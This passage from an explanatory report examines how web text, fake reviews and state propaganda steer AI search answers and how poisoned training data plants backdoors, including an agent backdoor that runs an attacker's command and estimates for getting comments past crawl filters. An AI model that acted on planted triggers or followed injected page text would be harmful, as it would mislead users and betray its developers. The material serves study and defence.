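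*From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison from outside moderation, using a classifier to predict which questions on the Stack Exchange forums would get a response. A version trained once gradually got worse, while the performance of one retrained every 13 weeks jumped back up after each retraining. However, few people on those forums were trying to fool the classifier, so the comparison tested ordinary change rather than evasion.

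Platforms can also train on artificial examples of evasive or hateful text before users write it, but this helps only if someone has correctly guessed what users will write. Roblox generates artificial chat lines because real users tend to settle on the same popular phrases, so rarer forms are missing from the data. *PersonaHate* generated posts on the six new topics and used 540 labelled examples to update detectors. The updated detectors beat every commercial tool on four of the topics.

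None of these experiments released the retrained model to users and recorded how they responded. They show that retraining can recover accuracy on text already collected, but not how long the recovery lasts. The convergence results described earlier do not guarantee that it will last, because they do not cover users who keep inventing new words.

### The cost to people who are not evading anything

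Some words that look like evasion or abuse are neither. Members of a group may use a slur among themselves with pride or affection, which linguists call *reclaiming* it. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, assuming that its author also belonged to the group. None of the systems reliably matched the community's labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. A platform often can't tell whether an author belongs to the group, so it may have to judge a post without knowing what the labellers assumed.

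Many platforms are now replacing older classifiers with language models that read a written policy each time they judge a post. In principle, a platform could then correct a mistake by editing the policy instead of retraining. When Chance and Chang added explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions, the models' stated reasons changed more than their decisions did.

Retraining can preserve such errors if the labels contain them. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites research showing that language associated with Black users, including dialect, is more likely to be labelled toxic in hate-speech datasets. In a survey cited by *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024), Black and trans users reported losing posts about their own experiences even though the posts followed the platform's rules. If those removals become training labels,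 the next model learns to repeat them. People who lose harmless posts also have a reason to start using algospeak, which makes algospeak a weaker sign of bad intent.

Classifiers can also wrongly flag ordinary words. In Britain, "gammon" means ham but has also become a political insult, so a classifier that learns the insult may start flagging recipes. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested how models handle new words by replacing one word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined term that means the same thing. Six of the 20 models changed their classification more than 10% of the time. Such a change can cause a model to miss abuse or flag a harmless post.

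A platform also chooses which errors it would rather make. Roblox says it trains its systems to miss as few violations as possible, "erring on the side of removing", though it also works to reduce false alarms.

### Reports and appeals as labels

Users report violations that the filter missed and appeal when it blocks harmless posts. Roblox draws training examples from both reports and appeals, and it adds the corrected example to the dataset when a reviewer overturns a decision on appeal. Neither source includes mistakes that nobody reports or appeals.

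*Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2025) describes five experiments in which Americans read invented comments and flagged any they would normally report. They flagged about half of the abusive comments, and were 17% to 63% more likely to flag abuse aimed at their own side than at the other, on issues such as party politics, vaccination and abortion. Real users probably report less, since the task asked participants to look out for offensive comments. In a UK survey the paper cites, only 20% of internet users had reported the last harmful content they saw.

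This bias would roughly cancel out on a platform with equal numbers from each side. Suppose instead that 80% of users belong to one side and that everyone is 50% more likely to report abuse against their own side. Abuse against the majority would then get about 27% more reports than equally common abuse against the minority. A classifier trained on the reported posts would get more examples of abuse against the majority and might become better at catching it.

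User reports can also make a coded word look more abusive than it is. Suppose 1,000 posts use the word and 300 of them are abusive. If users report half of the abusive posts and 2% of the others, moderators receive 150 abusive posts and 14 harmless ones. Even if moderators label every post correctly, 91% of the training examples containing the word are abusive, compared with 30% of all posts that use it. Appeals could correct some of this, but only if users appeal and the reviewer understands the word's harmless meaning. A reviewer who doesn't recognise a reclaimed slur will uphold the wrong label, which will then look more reliable because two decisions support it.

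Organised groups can exploit content moderation. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok* describes campaigns to get sex workers and LGBTQ+ creators silenced or banned by reporting them. European law gives some expert organisations a formal role in reporting content, as "trusted flaggers". *There is literally zero funding* (2026), a study of that role, also notes that people can misuse moderation to silence particular groups.

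Human review reduces the number of false labels but doesn't eliminate them. If moderators wrongly uphold 5% of reports against harmless posts, 200 such reports produce 10 false labels, while a campaign of 10,000 produces 500, all against the same people. No study described here measured how such a campaign affected a later model. The attackers may not intend to affect one, unlike the groups in a later section that coordinate to steer a model. Roblox is also exploring rules that AI would create automatically from user reports, so that it can respond before the next round of training. That would help against new slang, but it could also let a campaign of false reports take effect before anyone had checked them.

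## Does text written to win in AI search also change the models behind it?

A new web page can change an AI search tool's answers within a day, long before anyone trains a model on it. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes how such tools work. Software finds web pages that match the user's question and adds their text to the prompt, and a language model writes an answer based on that text. Engineers call this *retrieval-augmented generation*.

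A page can affect answers through retrieval or training, much as a résumé can affect one decision or the next model. A retrieved page stops affecting answers when the search engine stops returning it. A model trained on the page may repeat its content without linking to the source, and deleting the page does not change the trained model.

To find out whether a page has affected a model's parameters (its *weights*), researchers have to question the model with search turned off, but some of the best-known tests left search on.

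Website owners have tried to influence rankings for as long as search engines have existed. *Search engine optimisation* (SEO) means designing pages to rank highly in ordinary search results. The industry is worth more than $80 billion a year, according to *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026). *Generative engine optimisation* (GEO) means writing web pages so that AI search tools cite or recommend them. The same paper cites work by Aggarwal and others showing that an authoritative tone, quotations and statistics can affect whether a page appears in an answer.

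An honest hotel can do all of that, but other businesses use deception. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) reports that in March 2026, China Central Television exposed firms that had planted fake reviews online and got an invented brand into Chinese AI assistants' top recommendations within hours.

### What a few pages can do to an answer

Luo and Chen built a benchmark called FORGE to measure how often such fakes succeed once a search tool has found them. They chose 225 real products and services in 15 categories, ran a live search for each, and saved ten of the pages it returned. They replaced the most prominent brand in some of these pages with an invented one and changed nothing else. Twelve language models then read the saved pages and made recommendations. A fake counted as a success if the model's answer named the invented brand.

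When the top three pages named the fake brand, the models recommended it in 42.7% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 13.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for the most vulnerable model. Larger models were not reliably safer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the fake brand about three times as often as Gemini 3 Flash. No model named an invented brand in 275 checks with the original pages.

A single page in first place fooled the two most vulnerable models 27% of the time. In any position from second to tenth, the rate was between 1% and 4%.

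FORGE therefore starts after a seller has reached the top of the results, which is the hard part. Getting there may be easier than it sounds, because at least 52% of the first-place pages came from sites where anyone with an account can post, though few forum posts reach first place.

Luo and Chen also used real reviews of real products for the invented brands, which left few signs that the brands were fake. Reviews they made up from scratch fooled 11 of the 12 models even more often, so the use of real reviews doesn't explain the results. Adding a paragraph about the invented brand to a page that still praised a real one worked less well.

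When Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro recommended an invented screen protector, they described praise from online communities that none of the altered pages mentioned. If users post such answers online, the brand gains pages that appear independent, and a crawler may copy those too. FORGE didn't test whether this happens.

Zhang and colleagues put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open *deep-research agents*, systems that run many searches and combine the results into a report. The systems kept retrieving the same pages, even though running many searches might be expected to dilute the influence of any one page. One system retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products. Pages that users write or edit, mostly on Reddit, made up 17% to 23% of what the systems retrieved.

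The researchers then intercepted the search results and added about 13 words promoting a fictitious product or business to the summary of one frequently retrieved page. The agents received this summary in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the system, and 38% to 51% of the reports from those runs named the product or business. For one system, Co-STORM, that was 31% of all reports. When the agents read whole discussion threads, the added text made up at most 4% of a thread, but 30% to 53% of the reports that drew on such a thread still named the fictitious product or business.

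All three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so current agents may be harder to fool. Zhang and colleagues could not test commercial agents without putting false text on the live web, so they counted those agents' citations instead. In Gemini Deep Research's reports, 12.1% of citations led to user-written pages, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's agent.

People are already writing for these agents. After an early version of the study attracted publicity, a Reddit forum on medical supplements realised it was a target and changed its moderation. In a simulation with 460 questions from such forums, altering one page led an agent to recommend a non-existent compound 10% of the time.

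Neither experiment trained a model. With the original pages back in place, the same models would have given their original answers.

### Products and people that models know little about

In FORGE, the fake succeeded in 81.7% of cases for restaurants but only 22.8% for phones and computers. To find out why, Luo and Chen asked six models for recommendations without giving them any pages. The models were harder to fool in categories where they mostly named the same real brands (a correlation of −0.65 across the 15 categories).

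This is probably because training data contain a lot about well-known phones, so an unfamiliar name on a web page has to compete with names the model already associates with the question. For a restaurant in Shenzhen, the city used in the test, the model may have little to go on besides the retrieved pages. The test covered fifteen categories, which is too few to rule out other explanations, such as restaurant questions having no standard answer.

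Text that a model was trained on years ago still affects how easily a new page it retrieves can change its answers, and established brands benefit most from this.

Defences that rely on the model's existing knowledge put new businesses at a disadvantage. One filter allowed only brands that the model could have named without search. It removed the fake brand in 95% of cases, but also removed 62% to 79% of the legitimate recommendations. Such a filter can't distinguish an honest restaurant that opened last month from an invented one. A prompt warning the models about unfamiliar brands raised the rate of fake recommendations by 10.5 percentage points on average. Showing pages from edited publications first and user-written pages last cut the rate from 50.4% to 42.1% among six models, without discarding anything.

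In February 2026, BBC journalist Thomas Germain tried to change what AI tools said about him by publishing an article on his own website about the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists. He ranked himself first and cited a contest that never happened. He told Scientific American for *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Germain reports in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that Anthropic's Claude did not accept it. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone searches for this topic, so one page could easily dominate it.

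The hoax took effect within 24 hours, which points to retrieval, although the title of Schneier's blog post about it, *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), suggests that the page had entered a training set. A commenter on that post later shared an answer from the chatbot Grok that called Germain's article deliberately fake. This also points to retrieval, because other sites had covered the hoax by then, and their pages could correct the answer without any retraining.

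Germain was joking about himself, but someone could use the same gap to make claims about another person. Suppose a recruiter asks an AI search tool whether our applicant for the data analyst's job is trustworthy. The web has three pages about her, none of which mentions her character. A former colleague then posts a fourth that accuses her of fraud, and it is the only page that addresses the recruiter's question. If she were a chief executive with 10,000 pages about her, one more accusation would probably never reach the model.

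FORGE tested products and services, so applying its results to private individuals is an extrapolation. A page that exists in only one copy may leave no trace in a model's weights, so a little-known person is probably more exposed through retrieval than through training. But obscure details can still end up in the weights. In tests described below, a model with no search access reliably gave a small company's phone number, which had appeared in a press release.

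### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in many languages. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to research cited in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, warned that the sites seemed to target chatbots more than people, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported. Researchers call this tactic *LLM grooming*.

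In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in about a third of their answers. The two routes are easily confused. The headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data, but the article quotes a NewsGuard passage about "retrieved data".

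Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. They gave each of 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those answers used the link to support the false claim.

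Almost all the links appeared in answers to very specific questions that reputable outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to *data voids*, topics on which good sources are so scarce that a search tool returns bad ones. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, for not publishing the full set, and for counting an answer as repeating a claim even when it flagged the claim as disinformation.

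Their results are good evidence that chatbots rarely presented Pravda's claims as fact to people asking ordinary questions in 2025, but weaker evidence against grooming. Alyukov and colleagues expected successful grooming to produce links across all kinds of prompts, but anyone trying to steer chatbots would do best on topics nobody else covers. The page's author may still have written it to steer chatbots, even if a data void explains why it appears in their answers.

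Neither audit can show what is in the models' weights, because the chatbots could search the web. A link to a Pravda page shows that the chatbot retrieved it, but an answer that repeats a false claim without a link could come from a web search or from the weights.

### What models repeat without search

In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab tested a model without search. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that continues whatever text it receives. The researchers gave the model the openings of known articles and checked whether it produced the rest. They also looked for the articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use for training.

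The sources compared included RT, a Russian state broadcaster; Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation with a site called Reliable Russian News; and Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media under other names.

| Text | Presence in Common Crawl | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| RT article on "biolabs" in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
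| Reliable Russian News | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Glassbridge news pages | Pages without their articles | No |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release | Readable text | Yes, almost word for word |
| Pravda network | About 40,000 English pages by November 2025 | Not testable with this model |

Common Crawl's archive stored empty pages for the Glassbridge articles because the sites load their text with a script that Common Crawl's software doesn't run. Press releases on the same network did not have this problem.

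The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed. DFRLab predicts that the articles will "almost certainly" skew later models, but it has not tested one. Each monthly crawl holds around 2 billion items, so even if a single crawl included all 40,000 pages, they would make up about 0.002% of it. They could still influence models on topics that few other pages cover.

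If a model can recite an article, that is strong evidence that the text was in its training data, though the model may have learned it from another site's copy. Recitation doesn't show that the article changed the model's answers to ordinary questions. Models can also learn from text without memorising it, so a failure to recite an article doesn't prove that its text was missing from the training data.

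*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang et al., 2026) provides the best evidence that propaganda in training data can change a model's answers. The researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on little Chinese text, using news articles that the Chinese government had scripted. After 6,400 articles, its answers to political questions in Chinese were, almost 80% of the time, more favourable to the government than the original model's. Training on other state-controlled news about the same subjects, or on ordinary Chinese web text, also made the answers more favourable, but by less. Comparing the three kinds of text helps separate the effect of the scripts from the effect of learning more Chinese.

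The propaganda in that experiment was concentrated, while in a real training set it is mixed with other text. But it can still be common in documents on some topics. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training set, for long passages shared with state-coordinated news. They found matches in 1.64% of all documents, and in up to 24% of those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions.

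Commercial models seem to have learned from such text too. They completed distinctive state-media phrases from the first ten words 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as common phrases from the Chinese web. Messing, one of the paper's co-authors, repeated the test on models from 2026 and found substantially higher rates. Waight and colleagues report on the project's website that human raters who did not know which answer was which judged a model's Chinese answers about China more favourable than its English ones in 75.3% of comparisons. Those comparisons are less conclusive than the training experiment, because Chinese text may be more favourable to China for reasons other than state control.

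Chinese officials wrote the scripts for newspaper readers, and Waight and colleagues believe the influence on models has so far been unintentional. Their work shows that enough text can change a model's weights in a political direction, but not that anyone writing for AI search has done this.

A model's answers also don't necessarily favor the side its developers had in mind. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 and three versions of it that developers had fine-tuned for Ukrainian or Russian users. They ran the models without search or added instructions and asked about ten disputed claims, including denials of the killings at Bucha. When the questions were in Russian, a model made for Ukrainians resisted Russian disinformation least, and the one made for Russians rejected it most strongly. Four models are too few to show why, but Kamińska and Klynina think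 the mix of training text and the languages it covers matter more than a model's intended audience.

Decisions by honest publishers also affect the mix of text that models train on. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, traced state-owned and state-funded media through FineWeb, a large collection of web text for training. In English, these outlets supplied only 0.19% of pages in 2025, but the share of their pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise happened because independent broadcasters blocked crawlers while government-controlled outlets mostly stayed available.

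Some languages have so little text online that state media make up a large share of it. They account for 17.8% of FineWeb's pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian, though a sizeable minority of those pages come from independent outlets. These languages are the training equivalent of a data void, so a campaign would need far fewer pages to stand out in them than in English.

Pages written for search could also directly change the model that ranks results, as described earlier, since Google has trained such a model on its search logs. This loop would be shorter than the one through pretraining, but researchers would need access to the logs and to successive versions of the model to measure it.

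### What search and AI firms do about it

Google counts "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as spam. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that Google added this wording on 15 May 2026 to make clear that its existing rules cover AI answers. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* adds that Google may act against sites that break the rules. The policy governs what appears in Google Search, so a page that Google removes from its results can remain in Common Crawl, where other companies may train on it.

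The developers of TildeOpen, a language model for European languages, tried to keep propaganda out of the weights by removing the Pravda network and other domains restricted under EU law from the pretraining data. They also filtered Russian text on topics such as the war in Ukraine, because Russian law punishes people who contradict the state's position. *TildeOpen LLM* acknowledges that this may also have removed some ordinary public discussion. The developers did not train a second model without the filters because it would have cost too much, and they have not tested the finished model for political bias, so nobody knows how much the filtering helped.

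Blocking domains also misses copies. Only 12% of the matching documents that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX came from a known government or news site. A new site can also publish a lot before anyone adds it to a blocklist. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a supposed American think tank that an advertising firm set up with Israeli government money. Its website published about a hundred reports in nine days to influence chatbots. The column warns that such text becomes part of a model's training data, but cites no test of a model without search. The next section covers how much newly posted text survives the filters.

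## How much text does it take to poison a model, and can an ordinary author place it?

How many pages an author needs in a training set depends on what they want the model to do. The smallest numbers come from research on *backdoors*, which are poisoned behaviours that appear only when a trigger phrase is present. A model with a backdoor therefore behaves normally for almost everyone and passes ordinary tests.

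### The amount needed for a backdoor

Researchers used to state the amount of poison as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), for example, used 0.1%. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker who needed 0.1% of that would have to supply 260 million tokens, or roughly 2,000 novels.

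Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the share of poisoned data is the right measure. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They tested each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 training runs.

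Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and a string of random tokens. The backdoored model was supposed to write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured this with *perplexity*, a number that rises as text becomes harder to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly degraded.

With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

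The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens that the smallest model normally trained on, and 0.00016% of the 260 billion for the largest. The backdoor worked just as well in the largest model, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller.

A likely reason is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them gives the model almost no evidence about what should follow it. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution of the poisoned text.

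They found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Each example was less effective when many were packed close together in the training order, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate adjustments to the model.

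*Gaperon* (2025) planted two harmless backdoors of this kind in a released family of English and French language models. One trigger switches the output to French and the other to German. Each trigger had 25,600 samples, and the model saw each sample once. Models of all three sizes learned both triggers, and the larger ones learned them better. This confirms that such triggers work in finished models, but it doesn't test the threshold of 250 samples, because *Gaperon* used about a hundred times as many as Souly and colleagues.

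Producing gibberish and suddenly switching to German are also among the simplest behaviors a model can learn. An attacker could use gibberish to make a model useless on some topic, but that wouldn't make the model prefer one applicant or hotel to another.

### When the share matters after all

Adding clean data sometimes makes a backdoor stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a language model to answer everything in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model's output can carry traces of its habits that another copy of the same model picks up in training. A fresh copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German to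 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists help the model learn what triggers the German. In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always appear together, so either could be the cause. The clean lists have the task without the name, which rules out the task. The effect required at least about 500 poisoned lists, and unrelated clean text didn't produce it. A firm could therefore test a suspicious batch in isolation, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a backdoor after adding the rest of its data.

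Without a trigger, the poisoned text usually has to compete with other text on the same subject. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (*Layer of Truth*, 2025) tested this with 52 well-known facts, such as that hockey players hit a puck. They continued the pretraining of four small models only on text about these facts and varied how much of it was false. When 10% of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. When 50% was false, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time, and when 90% or more was false, they gave it over 55% of the time.

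These percentages are shares of the text about the 52 facts, not of all the models' training data. A false claim about a famous brand may have to outweigh millions of pages, while one about a small hotel may compete with only a dozen. That would fit the earlier results on restaurants and data voids, but it is an extrapolation, because Churina and colleagues used the same amount of text for every fact. In their experiment, familiar, concrete facts were actually easier to override than specialised ones.

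The poisoned share of the training data also matters to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data at random and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew as a power of the corrupted share. If the training set doubles, this attacker has to double the poison to keep the share the same, whereas an attacker who plants a trigger can keep using the same few hundred documents.

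Human ratings may be harder to poison than documents. Clarke and colleagues cite work by Rando and Tramèr on the preference ratings that developers use to fine-tune chatbots. A backdoor meant to make the model obey any harmful request failed when less than about 5% of the ratings were poisoned.

### Getting text past the crawler and the filters

In the experiments so far, the researchers put the poison into the training set themselves. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that outsiders could do it too, by buying expired web domains that public datasets still pointed to or by editing Wikipedia. Souly and colleagues report that Carlini's team estimated an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. But Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set, while 97% come from Common Crawl, the public web archive.

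Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at the rest of the web, particularly the comment boxes under articles and blog posts, many of which are open to anyone. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the chance that a comment reaches the training set by multiplying its chances of surviving each step along the way. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl for comment sections, replaced real comments in saved copies with their own, and ran the pages through the software and filters used for Dolma 3.

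| Step | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion of the page to plain text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the test for English | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The last three steps together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them, so the whole calculation is 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 0.13%.

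To get 250 poisoned pages into the training set, an author would have to try roughly 190,000 pages chosen at random from the crawl. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comments. An author who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300. At one comment a minute, that would take 105 hours, and a program could do it much faster.

Both numbers probably overstate an attacker's chances. To avoid harming live sites and their readers, Graf and colleagues tested posting only on a private copy of WordPress, the most common comment software, which they set to accept anonymous comments. On live sites, spam filters and moderators would remove some comments. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 (23%) accepted them from people without an account. The crawler also has to visit the page after the comment goes up, and other developers may filter more strictly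 than the makers of Dolma 3.

The two studies are also hard to combine because their texts differ in length. Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. So 250 comments would contain only about 3% as much poison. To match the experiment's 420,000 tokens, an author would need around 8,400 comments in the training set, and would have to post more than 210,000 to get that many in. Nobody has tested whether 250 short comments on otherwise normal pages would create a backdoor.

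An attacker's attempt on a random page of Common Crawl has a 0.13% chance of succeeding. Graf and colleagues correctly point out that 0.13% of the crawl is more documents than all of Wikipedia supplies, but an attacker would reach that share only by posting on every page with comments in the entire crawl.

The author's wording has little effect on whether a comment survives. Natural comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, slightly more often than the planted ones. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but survival did not significantly improve. The filters assess each page as a whole, and one short comment rarely changes the result.

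The content of the text matters more if the developer has a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, as some do. In Graf and colleagues' test, claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents. Random characters meant to make the model produce gibberish survived in only 1.2%, and a trigger phrase attached to harmful answers survived in 6.7%. Rewriting therefore most reliably removes the kind of poison that needs the fewest documents, while a seller's ordinary praise of her own product is more likely to get through.

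Advertising turned out to be useless for placing poisoned text in training data. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements, because advertisements usually load only when a person's browser opens the page.

A site owner can publish text on their own pages instead of in someone else's comment section. If whole pages passed the filters at the same 5.5% rate, which nobody has measured, an owner would need about 4,500 crawled pages to get 250 into the training set. A determined publisher can get far more pages than that archived. DFRLab found 37 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a full directory of its pages, which makes them easy to collect. However, archived pages don't always leave a detectable trace in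 a model, as the Doppelgänger pages in the previous section showed.

### What survives the rest of training

Before release, developers fine-tune a model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and, increasingly, carry out tasks. Any of this may weaken what the model learned from the poisoned text.

Graf and colleagues measured the loss with the kind of message a seller might want to spread. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included short questions and answers favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They tested how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Without the poison, the largest model did so 52.5% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to that figure.

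| Poisoned share of tokens | Rise after pretraining | Rise after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Instruction tuning on clean data removed most of the effect, and what remained hardly depended on the amount of poison. When the planted text was plain prose without labels marking questions and answers, no effect remained in the largest model, which preferred the promoted company 0.3 points less than an unpoisoned model did.

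Even the smallest of these amounts is more than most sellers could post. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% is 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 surviving comments. By HalfLife's estimates, a seller would have to post about 260,000 comments for that many to survive, and would gain about two points. A share of 0.1% would require about a million surviving comments.

Evidence on whether backdoors survive further training is mixed. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German. Fine-tuning on 2,000 German questions with English answers nearly eliminated it in Pythia. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had poisoned during fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But these examples taught almost the opposite of the backdoor, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does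 can't choose examples so well. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* reported more durable effects from poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. After fine-tuning on good answers and human preferences, models with up to 7 billion parameters still produced gibberish on cue, revealed text from their prompts and repeated a false belief. Poisoning meant to make them obey harmful requests mostly failed.

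The most worrying results come from AI agents, which act on a user's computer instead of only writing text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands, first fine-tuning it on examples, then fine-tuning it on human preferences, and finally having it practice tasks with a reward for success. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent run an attacker's command whenever the trigger appeared.

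The backdoor survived all three stages. With a trigger that can occur naturally in users' requests, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests. On a single attempt it did so 50.9% of the time. The 32-attempt figure was 51.9% for the agent with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for the one with 600 million. A rare trigger was much weaker, at 10.5% for the largest agent. Poisoned and clean agents did about equally well on ordinary tests, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

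But 0.1% of that training set is about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, again counting a request as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command:

| Poisoned documents | Success after all training |
|---|---|
| 250 | 0% in all five runs |
| 2,500 | 0% to 1.4% in four runs |
| 50,000 | 0.6%, 0.8% and 20.8% in three runs |

The runs differ in model size, trigger and the amount of clean text, and Hu and colleagues ran each set-up only once. Results can vary widely by chance, and in three repeats at the full dose, the 1.7-billion-parameter agent's success rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. These runs can't show where the threshold lies, or whether it depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data. They do show that 250 documents, enough to produce gibberish straight after pretraining, were far too few for a more complex behaviour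 that had to survive further training.

The two 2026 papers report opposite effects of model size. In Graf and colleagues' tests, the smallest model kept about 40% of its brand preference after instruction tuning, and the two largest kept less than 15%. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the backdoor was stronger in larger models. One possible explanation is that instruction tuning retrains how a model answers ordinary questions, including those about brands, but rarely includes anything like the trigger. Another is that the models were all small by current standards and the pattern would change at larger sizes. No one has yet planted both kinds of poison in the same models.

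Opinions can survive instruction tuning too. Waight and colleagues used 6,400 scripted articles to shift a model's answers in favour of the Chinese government (see the previous section), and the shift remained after standard English-language fine-tuning. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on the scripted articles answered no and described a "people's democracy". However, the questions were in Chinese, and English-language fine-tuning may have left the model's Chinese answers largely unchanged.

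### Applicants, sellers and site owners

A backdoor is impractical for a job applicant. She would have to place hundreds or thousands of documents in the pretraining data of a model that some employer will use a year or more later, and her own résumé, if it ends up on the public web, is only one document. The model's developer would then have to keep the documents, and their effect would have to last through the rest of training. No study described here planted a backdoor that raises a candidate's score, so even the number of documents needed is unknown.

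An organised attacker has more time than a single applicant and can write as many documents as needed. The attacker could also sell the trigger phrase, because a backdoor works for anyone who knows it. For people who screen résumés with a general language model, an organised attacker is a more realistic threat than a single applicant. The threat is still hypothetical, because the evidence covers gibberish, language switching and computer commands but not judgements of people.

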